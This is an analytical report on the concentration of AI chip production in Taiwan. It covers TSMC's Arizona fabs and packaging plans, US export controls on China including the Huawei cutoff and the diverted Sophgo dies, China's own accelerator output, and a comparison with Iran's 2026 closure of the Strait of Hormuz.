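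In June 2026 TSMC and Amkor signed a 10-year agreement to expand advanced packaging together in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). TSMC could then send its Phoenix wafers to a packaging plant in the same state. When Amkor began building its Arizona campus in October 2025, it expected to start production in early 2028.

The other project is TSMC's own packaging plant in Phoenix. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said in April 2026 that the company aimed to have CoWoS and 3D stacking there "before 2029", according to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. TSMC had started only early construction work by December, and it has not said which products the plant will handle.

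The size of these plants will matter as much as their opening dates. The unit of CoWoS capacity is the interposer wafer, which holds perhaps 15 Blackwell-sized packages. Packaging 200,000 accelerators a month would take about 13,000 wafers. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, forecasts that a single Taiwanese plant will pass 40,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. A plant a third of that size in Arizona could therefore handle a large supply of Blackwell dies, but a small pilot line could not.

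Intel does some advanced packaging in New Mexico and Malaysia, and Samsung and Amkor have lines in South Korea. They could not take over an order for Nvidia's Blackwell chips without further work. Intel's EMIB connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges set into the substrate instead of an interposer, so engineers would have to redesign the package, and probably the connections on the die, then test whether the new package survived heat and long use. Amkor's methods are closer to TSMC's CoWoS, but its customers would still have to qualify each product.

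On the July call, Wei welcomed EMIB-T, a newer version of Intel's packaging method, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers. The added capacity would ease the shortage, but EMIB packages containing dies made in Tainan, Taiwan, would still fail the test. A chip would pass if its dies came from Phoenix, its memory came from Korea, and Intel packaged it in New Mexico. This supply chain could exist before TSMC's own packaging plant opens if a customer had already designed a chip for it.

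Memory production is also tied to Taiwan. Each HBM stack sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls the flow of data between the memory and the processor, and TrendForce lists HBM base dies among the uses of TSMC's 3 nm process. SK Hynix agreed in 2024 to use TSMC for the base dies of HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Samsung can make its own base dies. A blockade could therefore reduce H even if the memory plants were safe.

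The table applies the test at several dates, assuming current schedules hold. It excludes accelerators made in mainland China and any stocks of finished parts.

| Cutoff begins | Processors made outside Taiwan | Packaging outside Taiwan | Accelerators that could still be finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Blackwell dies from the first Arizona fab | No TSMC CoWoS; other lines would need redesigned or requalified products | Close to none of the main models at first |
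| End of 2027 | The same, plus the first 3 nm dies from Arizona | Little change | Few, despite a growing supply of dies |
| End of 2028 | Larger volumes at 4 nm and 3 nm | Amkor's first production, possibly TSMC's | A useful number, limited by the size of the packaging lines |
| Early 2030s | 2 nm and A16 as well | Several plants, if builders keep to their plans | Perhaps a quarter to a third of TSMC's normal AI output |

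The last estimate assumes that packaging grows in step with the planned 30% share of the newest wafer capacity. It also assumes, optimistically, that Arizona is self-sufficient. A fab cut off from TSMC's headquarters would have to find photomasks, spare parts and experienced engineers elsewhere, and its yields could fall when something went wrong.

### Moving to Samsung, Intel or Rapidus

A customer that moves production from a TSMC fab in Taiwan to one in Arizona can keep its design, but switching to another company's process requires a new physical layout and often changes to the chip to suit different transistors and wiring.

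Wei told analysts in July that it takes about five years for a customer to learn another foundry's process, make test chips, work through the problems and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. TSMC benefits when customers believe this. If the other foundry already had free lines, the first accelerators would take roughly 26 to 31 months: a year to redesign the chip, 9 to 12 months to bring it into production and five to seven months to make the accelerators. An emergency might shorten some of these steps, but a design error that required new masks would add months.

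The delay is much shorter if the customer adapts its chip for another manufacturer beforehand. A company with a tested Samsung or Intel version would have to wait only for manufacturing. But it would have to pay to design and support both versions, and the second would earn it little in normal years.

**Samsung** has the most complete set of factories. It makes leading-edge logic and HBM and does its own advanced packaging, mostly in South Korea. The country had 31% of the world's capacity below 10 nm in 2022, while the main AI chip designers used only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025. On paper, Samsung had more than enough machines to make the processors for all of that year's accelerators. This comparison overstates how much Samsung could supply, since its capacity includes older 7 nm lines and is shared with other customers, and AI demand has grown since. Still, it suggests that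 the main difficulty is adapting designs and achieving good yields rather than a lack of equipment.

Samsung's record on yields is mixed. It announced 3 nm production in June 2022, months before TSMC, but then struggled to make enough working chips to attract large customers. Samsung made Nvidia's 2020 generation of gaming processors, but TSMC made the data-centre version. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for AI chips from Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas. An established accelerator designer would learn a good deal from that plant's results before committing a flagship product to Samsung.

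**Intel** could in principle both fabricate and package chips in the United States. It has made chips in Arizona on 18A, its most advanced process, since 2025, and its packaging plant in New Mexico is open. It would still have to buy HBM from another company. The US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025, so the company has strong political support. Its weakness is inexperience with outside customers. Intel developed its processes mainly for its own processors, and the first large 18A products were Intel designs.

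On TSMC's July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said that several American companies appeared to be in discussions with Samsung and Intel. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, answered that money and government support were welcome, but that technology, manufacturing and customer trust decided who won orders. Intel seems more likely to start with packaging, since a customer can try its EMIB packaging technology while TSMC still makes the processor.

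**Rapidus** is the least ready of the three. Japanese companies founded it in 2022 with heavy government support, and it is developing a 2 nm process with technology from IBM. It showed working 2 nm transistors at its plant in Hokkaido in July 2025 and planned to begin mass production in 2027. Producing wafers with many good accelerator dies is much harder than making working transistors, and Rapidus has no history of high-volume production. It has to raise yields, find customers and develop packaging at the same time. If it succeeds, it could add to supply around 2030, but it would contribute almost nothing in a crisis before then.

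### The trade agreement and the 40% aim

The United States is trying to speed up the move of chip production out of Taiwan. In January 2026 it signed a trade agreement with Taiwan under which Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries. Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit to help them, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026).

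The United States is using tariffs to press Taiwanese chip companies to manufacture there. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law allows the president to tax imports on national security grounds, and the companies can avoid these tariffs by investing enough in American production. Under terms the US Commerce Department announced in January, a company building a US plant may import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity tariff-free during construction. After the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its new US capacity. A company that used all of this later allowance would make one chip in the United States for every 1.5 it imported, or 40% of its US supply.

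The administration's wider aim uses the same percentage, but accounts of that aim differ. According to the Stimson Center, the aim is for domestic production to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. But in the Reuters headline it cites, Taiwan calls a "40% shift of chip capacity" to the United States "impossible". These are very different targets. If American buyers took half of the world's advanced chips, for example, 40% of their demand would be only 20% of world production.

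Taiwan's reply is convincing if the target is 40% of its capacity. By January 2029 TSMC should have two Arizona fabs in volume production and perhaps a third starting up. Even the planned 30% share of its newest capacity depends on fabs that will open later. The target for US demand is less clearly out of reach, especially if "advanced" includes 4 nm and Intel's own processors count, but meeting it would still require unusually fast expansion. Varadarajan and colleagues forecast that the United States would have 28% of capacity below 10 nm by 2032. That may now be too low, because TSMC has since added $200 billion to its Arizona plans, but the administration's deadline is three years earlier.

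Neither version of the target includes a requirement for where the chips must be packaged. A die made in Phoenix could count towards the 40% and still have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, so the United States could move closer to its target without being any better prepared for a blockade.

Taiwan also limits how quickly TSMC can move its best technology abroad. The government reviews large overseas investments and has long wanted the newest process to stay on the island, partly because many Taiwanese see the industry as a source of protection. In late 2025 officials described the standard as "N-2", meaning a foreign fab may use only technology at least two generations behind the newest in Taiwan. An earlier version required a gap of one generation.

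How strict the rule is depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC calls A14, due in 2028, a full step beyond 2 nm. The planned 3 nm production in Arizona in 2027 would be one generation behind Taiwan if A16 is only a variant of 2 nm, and two if A16 counts separately. So far the rule has probably delayed TSMC less than ordinary engineering has. TSMC began 3 nm production in Taiwan in late 2022, almost five years before its target for Arizona, and it has good reason to introduce each process near the engineers who developed it.

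A strict two-generation gap would matter more for AI if the Arizona fabs began to catch up. At the start of 2026, Taiwan's newest process in volume production was 2 nm. One generation back is 3 nm, which Rubin uses, and two generations back is the 5 nm family, which includes Blackwell's process. With a strict gap, American fabs could make the previous generation of accelerators, but the processors for the current one would still come from Taiwan.

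## How the United States restricts China's access to chips made in Taiwan

The United States first used its legal leverage over TSMC in 2020 to stop it from making chips for China's Huawei. It has since extended the restrictions to powerful AI chips for any customer in China.

### How US law reaches a Taiwanese factory

American export law mainly covers goods that leave the United States. It also covers foreign goods with enough American content, usually more than 25% of their value when the buyer is in China. Chips from Hsinchu can fall below that threshold because most of their value comes from work done in Taiwan.

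The foreign direct product rule covers many of the goods that the content test misses. It applies American export law to a product made abroad if the answer to three questions is yes:

1. Is the product of a type that the rule covers?
2. Did the manufacturer make it with listed American technology or software, or with equipment that derives from them?
3. Is it going to a country, company or use that the rule names?

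The seller then needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, even if the product never enters the United States.

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict exports of foreign-made chips produced with American technology. It can cover almost all advanced chips because every leading-edge fab uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. To avoid the rule, a fab would have to replace those machines across hundreds of process steps.

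BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal sale. It can also forbid American companies to supply the offender, and a fab would soon struggle without their spare parts and servicing. Washington would be reluctant to cut off TSMC's supplies, because that would shut down the main source of Nvidia's processors. But TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers and has little reason to take the risk.

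### The Huawei cutoff of 2020

Huawei makes telecoms equipment, phones and AI accelerators. In 2019 it was TSMC's second-largest customer, providing about 14% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC made Huawei's Kirin phone processors and its first large accelerator, the Ascend 910.

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that anyone sending it goods covered by American export law needed a licence. TSMC concluded that its chips fell below the 25% threshold and kept supplying Huawei.

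On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei had designed and that a foundry made with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. The rule gave foundries 120 days to deliver wafers already in production, about as long as a wafer takes to make, so shipments ended in mid-September. Huawei could still buy standard chips from other designers, such as Taiwan's MediaTek, until August, when BIS extended the rule to any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale.

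Huawei had stockpiled chips, but its supply ran down. It sold its Honor phone brand in late 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021. TSMC hardly suffered. Other customers took the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's revenue in dollars rose by about 31% in 2020.

Huawei returned in August 2023 with a new advanced phone processor made by SMIC, China's largest foundry, on a 7 nm process. Huawei's last phone chip from TSMC had used a 5 nm process. After three years, Huawei had a domestic supplier but was using an older process, and TSMC had moved on to 3 nm.

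### Controls on a whole class of chips

In October 2022 BIS moved from restricting named companies to restricting all powerful AI chips bound for China, and it applied a foreign direct product rule to them. It also restricted chipmaking equipment. The chip rules now rely on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 2022 rules set a limit equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 but applied it only to chips with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections.

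The October 2023 rules removed the condition about connections, which ended H800 sales. They also required licences for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. In December 2024, BIS also restricted sales of HBM. That month it added foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

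### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

All of these rules rely on the foundry knowing who its real customer is. In October 2024, four years after the cutoff, the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. TSMC had made such dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was not on the Entity List at the time. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments.

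The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million of these dies, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI puts the value of the wafers at about $500 million. The two estimates are consistent if a 7 nm wafer cost about $10,000. At that price, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, and 2.9 million dies would mean 58 good ones per wafer. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the yield would be about 72%, which is plausible.

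The diverted stock could have supplied every Ascend 910B and 910C that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, with about a million dies left over. By Epoch AI's count, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs, with one die each, and 610,000 910Cs, with two. These would have needed about 1.5 million good dies, or 1.9 million if packaging ruined a fifth of them. SMIC also made some of Huawei's dies, so the share that came from the diverted stock is uncertain.

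The US Commerce Department responded within weeks, ordering TSMC in November 2024 to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips made at 7 nm or below. In January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List. In April 2025, news outlets reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, about twice the value of the wafers.

### New duties for foundries

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) now requires foundries to presume that any advanced logic chip (roughly, one made at 16 nm or below) is a restricted data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if a trusted company designed the chip. Otherwise, the foundry or a trusted packaging company must confirm that the finished chip has too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator. The basic limit is 30 billion transistors.

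BIS approves some chip designers individually and temporarily treats others as "authorized". An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed friendly country, have no Chinese parent, and agree to give the foundry information that the foundry will pass to BIS, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. In April, BIS (2026) extended the deadline to apply for full approval to 31 December 2026.

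Chinese designers could not use the route for trusted designers, but they could use the technical checks until BIS removed that option in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the routes open to a foundry or packaging company now depend on where the designer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said TSMC would generally limit these customers to 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC is also checking their parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes. A third person said some Chinese AI chip designers were using TSMC's 7 nm process until the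 rule took effect on 19 November. So the 2020 cutoff ended TSMC's open business with Huawei, but other Chinese AI companies kept some access to its advanced fabs for six more years.

Taiwan also has its own export controls. In June 2025 its trade authority added 601 organisations from several countries, including Huawei and SMIC, to its control list for strategic high-tech goods, so Taiwanese companies now need their government's permission to supply them. American rules already covered the most advanced chips, so the listing probably mattered more for other goods, such as materials and equipment for building fabs. The listing would also keep some restrictions in place if Washington relaxed its own.

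### Nvidia's sales to China in December 2026

American policy on finished accelerators has been much less steady. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, but it reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It then decided to allow sales of the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more memory.

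Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security would judge applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip had a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, with a TPP of 15,832. The B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, and multiplying 13,500 by the bit length of 4 gives a TPP of 54,000, which exceeds the limit. H200s bound for China had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

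Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was now part of the obstacle, because it also required import licences. In August it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American allowance was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

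Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter, but Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November that the company had stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang stepped down that month, announced the decision. It ends Nvidia's direct sales of advanced accelerators to China for now. The company chose to halt sales, whereas the government made the January rule on H200 licences.

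Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, reported in November that Washington had received licence applications covering 3.4 million chips and approved 879,000, many of which had not shipped. If all the approved chips were H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026.

Chinese developers can also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said this would bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, equal to about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, so it would cover any data centre large enough to train a leading model.

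Data centres abroad may already have been important to Chinese AI developers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have happened there. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to tell how much computing power those companies will lose under the rule.

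### China's own production

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it relies on the previous generation, which prints with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits 224 million.

TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that SMIC could make a phone processor on N+3 but expected poor yields on larger AI chips. Huawei seems to have responded by using smaller dies. Its newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, compared with 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the simple yield model from the first section gives a yield of about 18% for a 665 mm² die and about 35% for a 400 mm² die. The smaller die almost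 doubles the share of usable silicon but makes the chip less powerful.

SMIC is also slower than TSMC. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged processor, while chips made on similar nodes at TSMC take about three, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Even so, SMIC can probably make more processors than Huawei can use. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026. Huawei takes 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, takes 11%, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*. Huawei's share would be about 26,000 wafers a month, enough for more than seven million Ascend 950s a year at 50 good dies per wafer, which a 35% yield implies. Phone chips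 use some of this capacity and real output will be lower, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million accelerators in 2026.

The shortage is in memory. Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 estimate by where the memory comes from:

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from a stockpile and earlier smuggling | 430,000 |
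| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The smuggling figures are speculative because they rest on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors. The estimate for Chinese HBM is also uncertain. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its supply.

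Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power. The gap in chip numbers is smaller. Nvidia should make about 5.9 million accelerators, roughly four times as many as Huawei, but each is far more powerful. The comparison leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese designers, as well as software, which would probably widen the gap. Huawei engineers tried to help the Chinese developer DeepSeek train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

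Better lithography is unlikely to help China soon. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that generated EUV light but had not yet made working chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and thinks SMIC will be unable to get beyond the equivalent of 5 nm before then. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking two layers of processor circuits, but the first Ascend chip with that design is not due until 2030.

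### Whether the controls slow China or speed its self-sufficiency

The case that the controls work rests on this gap. Huawei was designing for TSMC's newest processes in 2020 and would presumably still be doing so without the cutoff. Its best chip today does about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as the H100, which came out four years earlier. Weak demand does not explain the low output. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200, and Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough chips, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

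Much of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 used TSMC dies and Korean memory, so it is poor evidence that China can manage without either. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. Foundries and memory makers improve by filling orders, as TMSC did, and before 2020 Huawei's best orders went to Taiwan. Now 15 Chinese AI chip companies compete for SMIC's advanced production lines, according to TMTPost. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding HBM production, and SemiAnalysis expects it to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Chinese AI developers also have a stronger reason to help Huawei fix its software.

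Beijing's behaviour fits this argument. It refused most H200 deliveries even when Washington allowed them, and the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading in the long run.

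Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects the two companies to dominate sales for AI servers in China, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a similar forecast. These forecasts are weaker evidence of self-sufficiency than they look, because the domestic share rises to 100% when foreign sales stop, even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. Beijing's ambition to be self-sufficient also predates the controls, since it set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, five years before the United States added Huawei to the Entity List.

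The two arguments are compatible, because the controls can reduce China's computing power now while giving its chipmakers the orders they need to improve. Caixin, for example, expected the November rule to hurt Chinese model developers and benefit Chinese makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. Proponents of the two arguments disagree about how long the controls will reduce China's computing power.

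On current evidence, China should remain far behind in AI chip production until at least 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s that year, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei's output would matter more if production in Taiwan stopped, and some critics argue that US export controls weaken deterrence by leaving China with less to lose from an attack on Taiwan.

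## The comparison with the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz within days. Commentators soon drew parallels with Taiwan. In April a column in the Taipei Times likened the Taiwan Strait to Hormuz, "but for semiconductors", and Klingler-Vidra compared a loss of Taiwan's chips with the disruption to Gulf shipping. The World Economic Forum (2026) compared straits with chip factories and wrote that "the geography is different, but the logic is identical".

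The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas (LNG) passed through Hormuz.
2. Closing the strait did serious harm to the world economy.
3. Taiwan makes a much larger share of the world's advanced chips, and they are harder to replace than oil.
4. Losing Taiwan's chips would therefore do more harm than closing Hormuz did.

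Johnson (2026), in *Forget the Strait of Hormuz*, puts the economic risk of a Chinese move against Taiwan at $10.6 trillion. But a war there would also disrupt shipping, finance and trade with China, so the figure does not isolate the cost of losing Taiwan's chips.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that, for any product, the harm from losing a supply grows with the supplier's market share and the difficulty of replacing it. This assumption is doubtful for oil and chips because economies use them so differently.

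### How Iran closed the strait

The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 km wide at its narrowest, with Iran on its northern side. About 138 ships a day passed through it before the war, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts the pre-war oil flow at 20 million barrels a day.

Many analysts had assumed that Iran would not dare to close the strait, because it would need scores of sea mines and would block its own oil exports. Fishman (2026), a former US sanctions official who wrote a book on chokepoints, explains in *How to Fight an Economic War* how Iran got around both problems. Iran hit a small number of ships with fairly cheap drones and missiles, which was enough to make other owners hold back their ships, while tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing. Iran also laid some mines, according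 to *The maritime chokepoints that could be worse than Hormuz* (Labh, 2026).

Private companies and their crews decide whether to sail. Thomas (2026), in *The Strait That Could Break the Pacific*, quotes the defence analyst Mark Cancian, who argued in August that the US Navy could not declare the strait open, because owners, insurers and crews would judge the risk for themselves. Insurers sell war-risk cover separately for dangerous waters and can raise the price within days of an attack.

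Figures from November show why so few attacks can stop so much traffic. Schuler (2026), in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, reported that in one week UK Maritime Trade Operations, a British naval office that tracks threats to shipping, counted 308 crossings and eight security incidents in the region, five of them in the strait itself. None of the ships was reported sunk. The chance of an incident in the strait was a little under 2% per crossing. At 2%, a tanker that crossed 20 times in a year would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

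Iran also tried to control which ships could pass through the strait. Cancian wrote that ships needed Iran's permission to pass, although no government had confirmed making such a deal. *Beyond Hormuz* (Cronin, Harris et al., 2026) mentions Iranian efforts to extract payment for safe passage. Iranian forces have seized five foreign vessels since the war began, by one tracking firm's count. A state that charges for passage, rather than blocking everyone, can earn money from a chokepoint and reward friendly countries. For chips, the closest equivalent is the 25% tariff that Washington attached to Nvidia's H200 sales to China.

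The United States answered with a blockade of Iranian ships and goods, so Iran soon lost the advantage of exporting while its neighbours could not.

### The position in December 2026

Nine months later the strait is only partly open, and the published figures can seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Many tankers now switch off their transponders, the devices that broadcast a ship's position. *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists* (Tan, 2026) noted in September that visible traffic had fallen to a trickle while Gulf producers kept exporting on ships with their transponders off.

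| Measure | Before the war | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings visible by transponder | About 138 a day | About 8 a day in early December |
| All known crossings, including ships with transponders off | About 138 a day | About 44 a day in mid-November |
| Oil through the strait | 20 million barrels a day | 10–12 million in early December |
| Gulf oil exports by all routes, excluding Oman | About 25 million barrels a day | 18.4 million in October |

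The second row relies partly on US figures that the British office could not verify. PressTV's *Hormuz oil flows plunge nearly 50% below pre-war levels* (2026) gave a lower figure for the oil flow, 8 million barrels a day by 15 November, down from 13 million in late October. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster that has an interest in making Iran's control of the strait look strong, and its tracker seems to count crude oil separately from other liquids. Even so, both estimates imply that far more oil is moving than the visible traffic suggests.

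Attacks on commercial ships continue. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank, recorded 33 strikes in November, 18 of them involving crude oil tankers. US forces patrol a narrow corridor off Oman and still enforce the blockade of Iranian crude.

Oil prices have swung widely. Brent crude, the main international benchmark, was above $100 a barrel in late July, according to Axios' *It's one choke point after another in the global economy* (2026). Physical North Sea crude peaked at $136 in October and had fallen to about $93 by mid-November. Diesel prices have fallen less because Gulf exports of refined products remain at about half their pre-war level. In Europe, diesel cost nearly $180 a barrel in November, 77% more than before the war.

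### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is accurate, but some of the oil that passes through Hormuz could be exported another way. Fishman writes that Hormuz has no alternative routes. This is true for ships and for Qatar's LNG, but Saudi Arabia has an oil pipeline to the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates has one to Fujairah, a port outside the strait. Neither route is completely safe. By August the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, were attacking Saudi shipping at the southern end of the Red Sea.

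The second premise is also sound. The IEA calls the Hormuz crisis the largest energy supply shock in history, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Gulf exports in October were about 6.5 million barrels a day below their pre-war level, a shortfall equal to roughly 6% of world oil use. A fairly small shortage can cause a large price rise because drivers, airlines and farmers cannot quickly cut their consumption.

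But the oil market has also adapted. Exports have partly recovered, and the IEA now expects world supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter. Reserves helped fill the gap. IEA members agreed in March to release a record 400 million barrels and plan to make another 71 million available by the end of February 2027. The additional 71 million would cover October's shortfall for only 11 days. In August, when renewed fighting cut exports again, gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026) reported that stocks were running down.

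The third premise is the strongest part of the analogy. If all the oil shipped through Hormuz disappeared, producers elsewhere would still supply about 80% of the world's oil, and refineries could use much of it with modest adjustments. Without Taiwan, factories elsewhere could at first finish almost none of the main accelerator models, and catching up would take years.

The harm from losing Hormuz oil or TSMC's chips depends on how soon users would run short and what they would have to stop doing. A larger market share does not establish greater harm, and neither does higher revenue. At $70 a barrel, the oil that crossed Hormuz before the war was worth about $510 billion a year, roughly four times TSMC's 2025 revenue of $122 billion, but the products that need TSMC's chips are worth much more than the chips.

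### Where oil and chips differ

| | Strait of Hormuz | Taiwan's AI chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Large public and commercial oil reserves | Few spare new chips, but a large number already in service |
| Other routes | Pipelines for some of the oil | Aircraft, and ports that ships can reach from the Pacific |
| Substitutes | Oil from elsewhere, other fuels, lower consumption | Older chips and a small supply from other factories |
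| Time to restart | Days in principle, much longer if shippers fear attack | Days after a brief stoppage, months or years after damage |
| Who can close it | Iran by force; the United States can block Iranian ships | China by force; the United States and Taiwan through export rules |
| Harm to the one who closes it | Small for Iran until the US blockade | Large for China if it disrupts its own trade and chip supply |

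People burn oil once, so they need more of it every day, and closing Hormuz raised fuel prices for almost everyone within days. AI accelerators last for years, so AI companies would keep the computing power they had when a cutoff of Taiwan's chips began. Makers of phones, cars and servers need new chips for each unit, so a cutoff would halt some assembly lines well before it noticeably slowed AI research.

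Most finished chips leave Taiwan by air, while oil has to go by ship or pipeline. A Blackwell rack with 72 accelerators weighs about 1.4 tonnes and sells for around $3 million, or more than $2,000 per kilogram, while crude oil at $93 a barrel is worth about 70 cents per kilogram. At 5 kg each with packing, the 5.9 million accelerators that Nvidia should make in 2026 would fit on about 270 flights by a large cargo plane, or roughly five a week.

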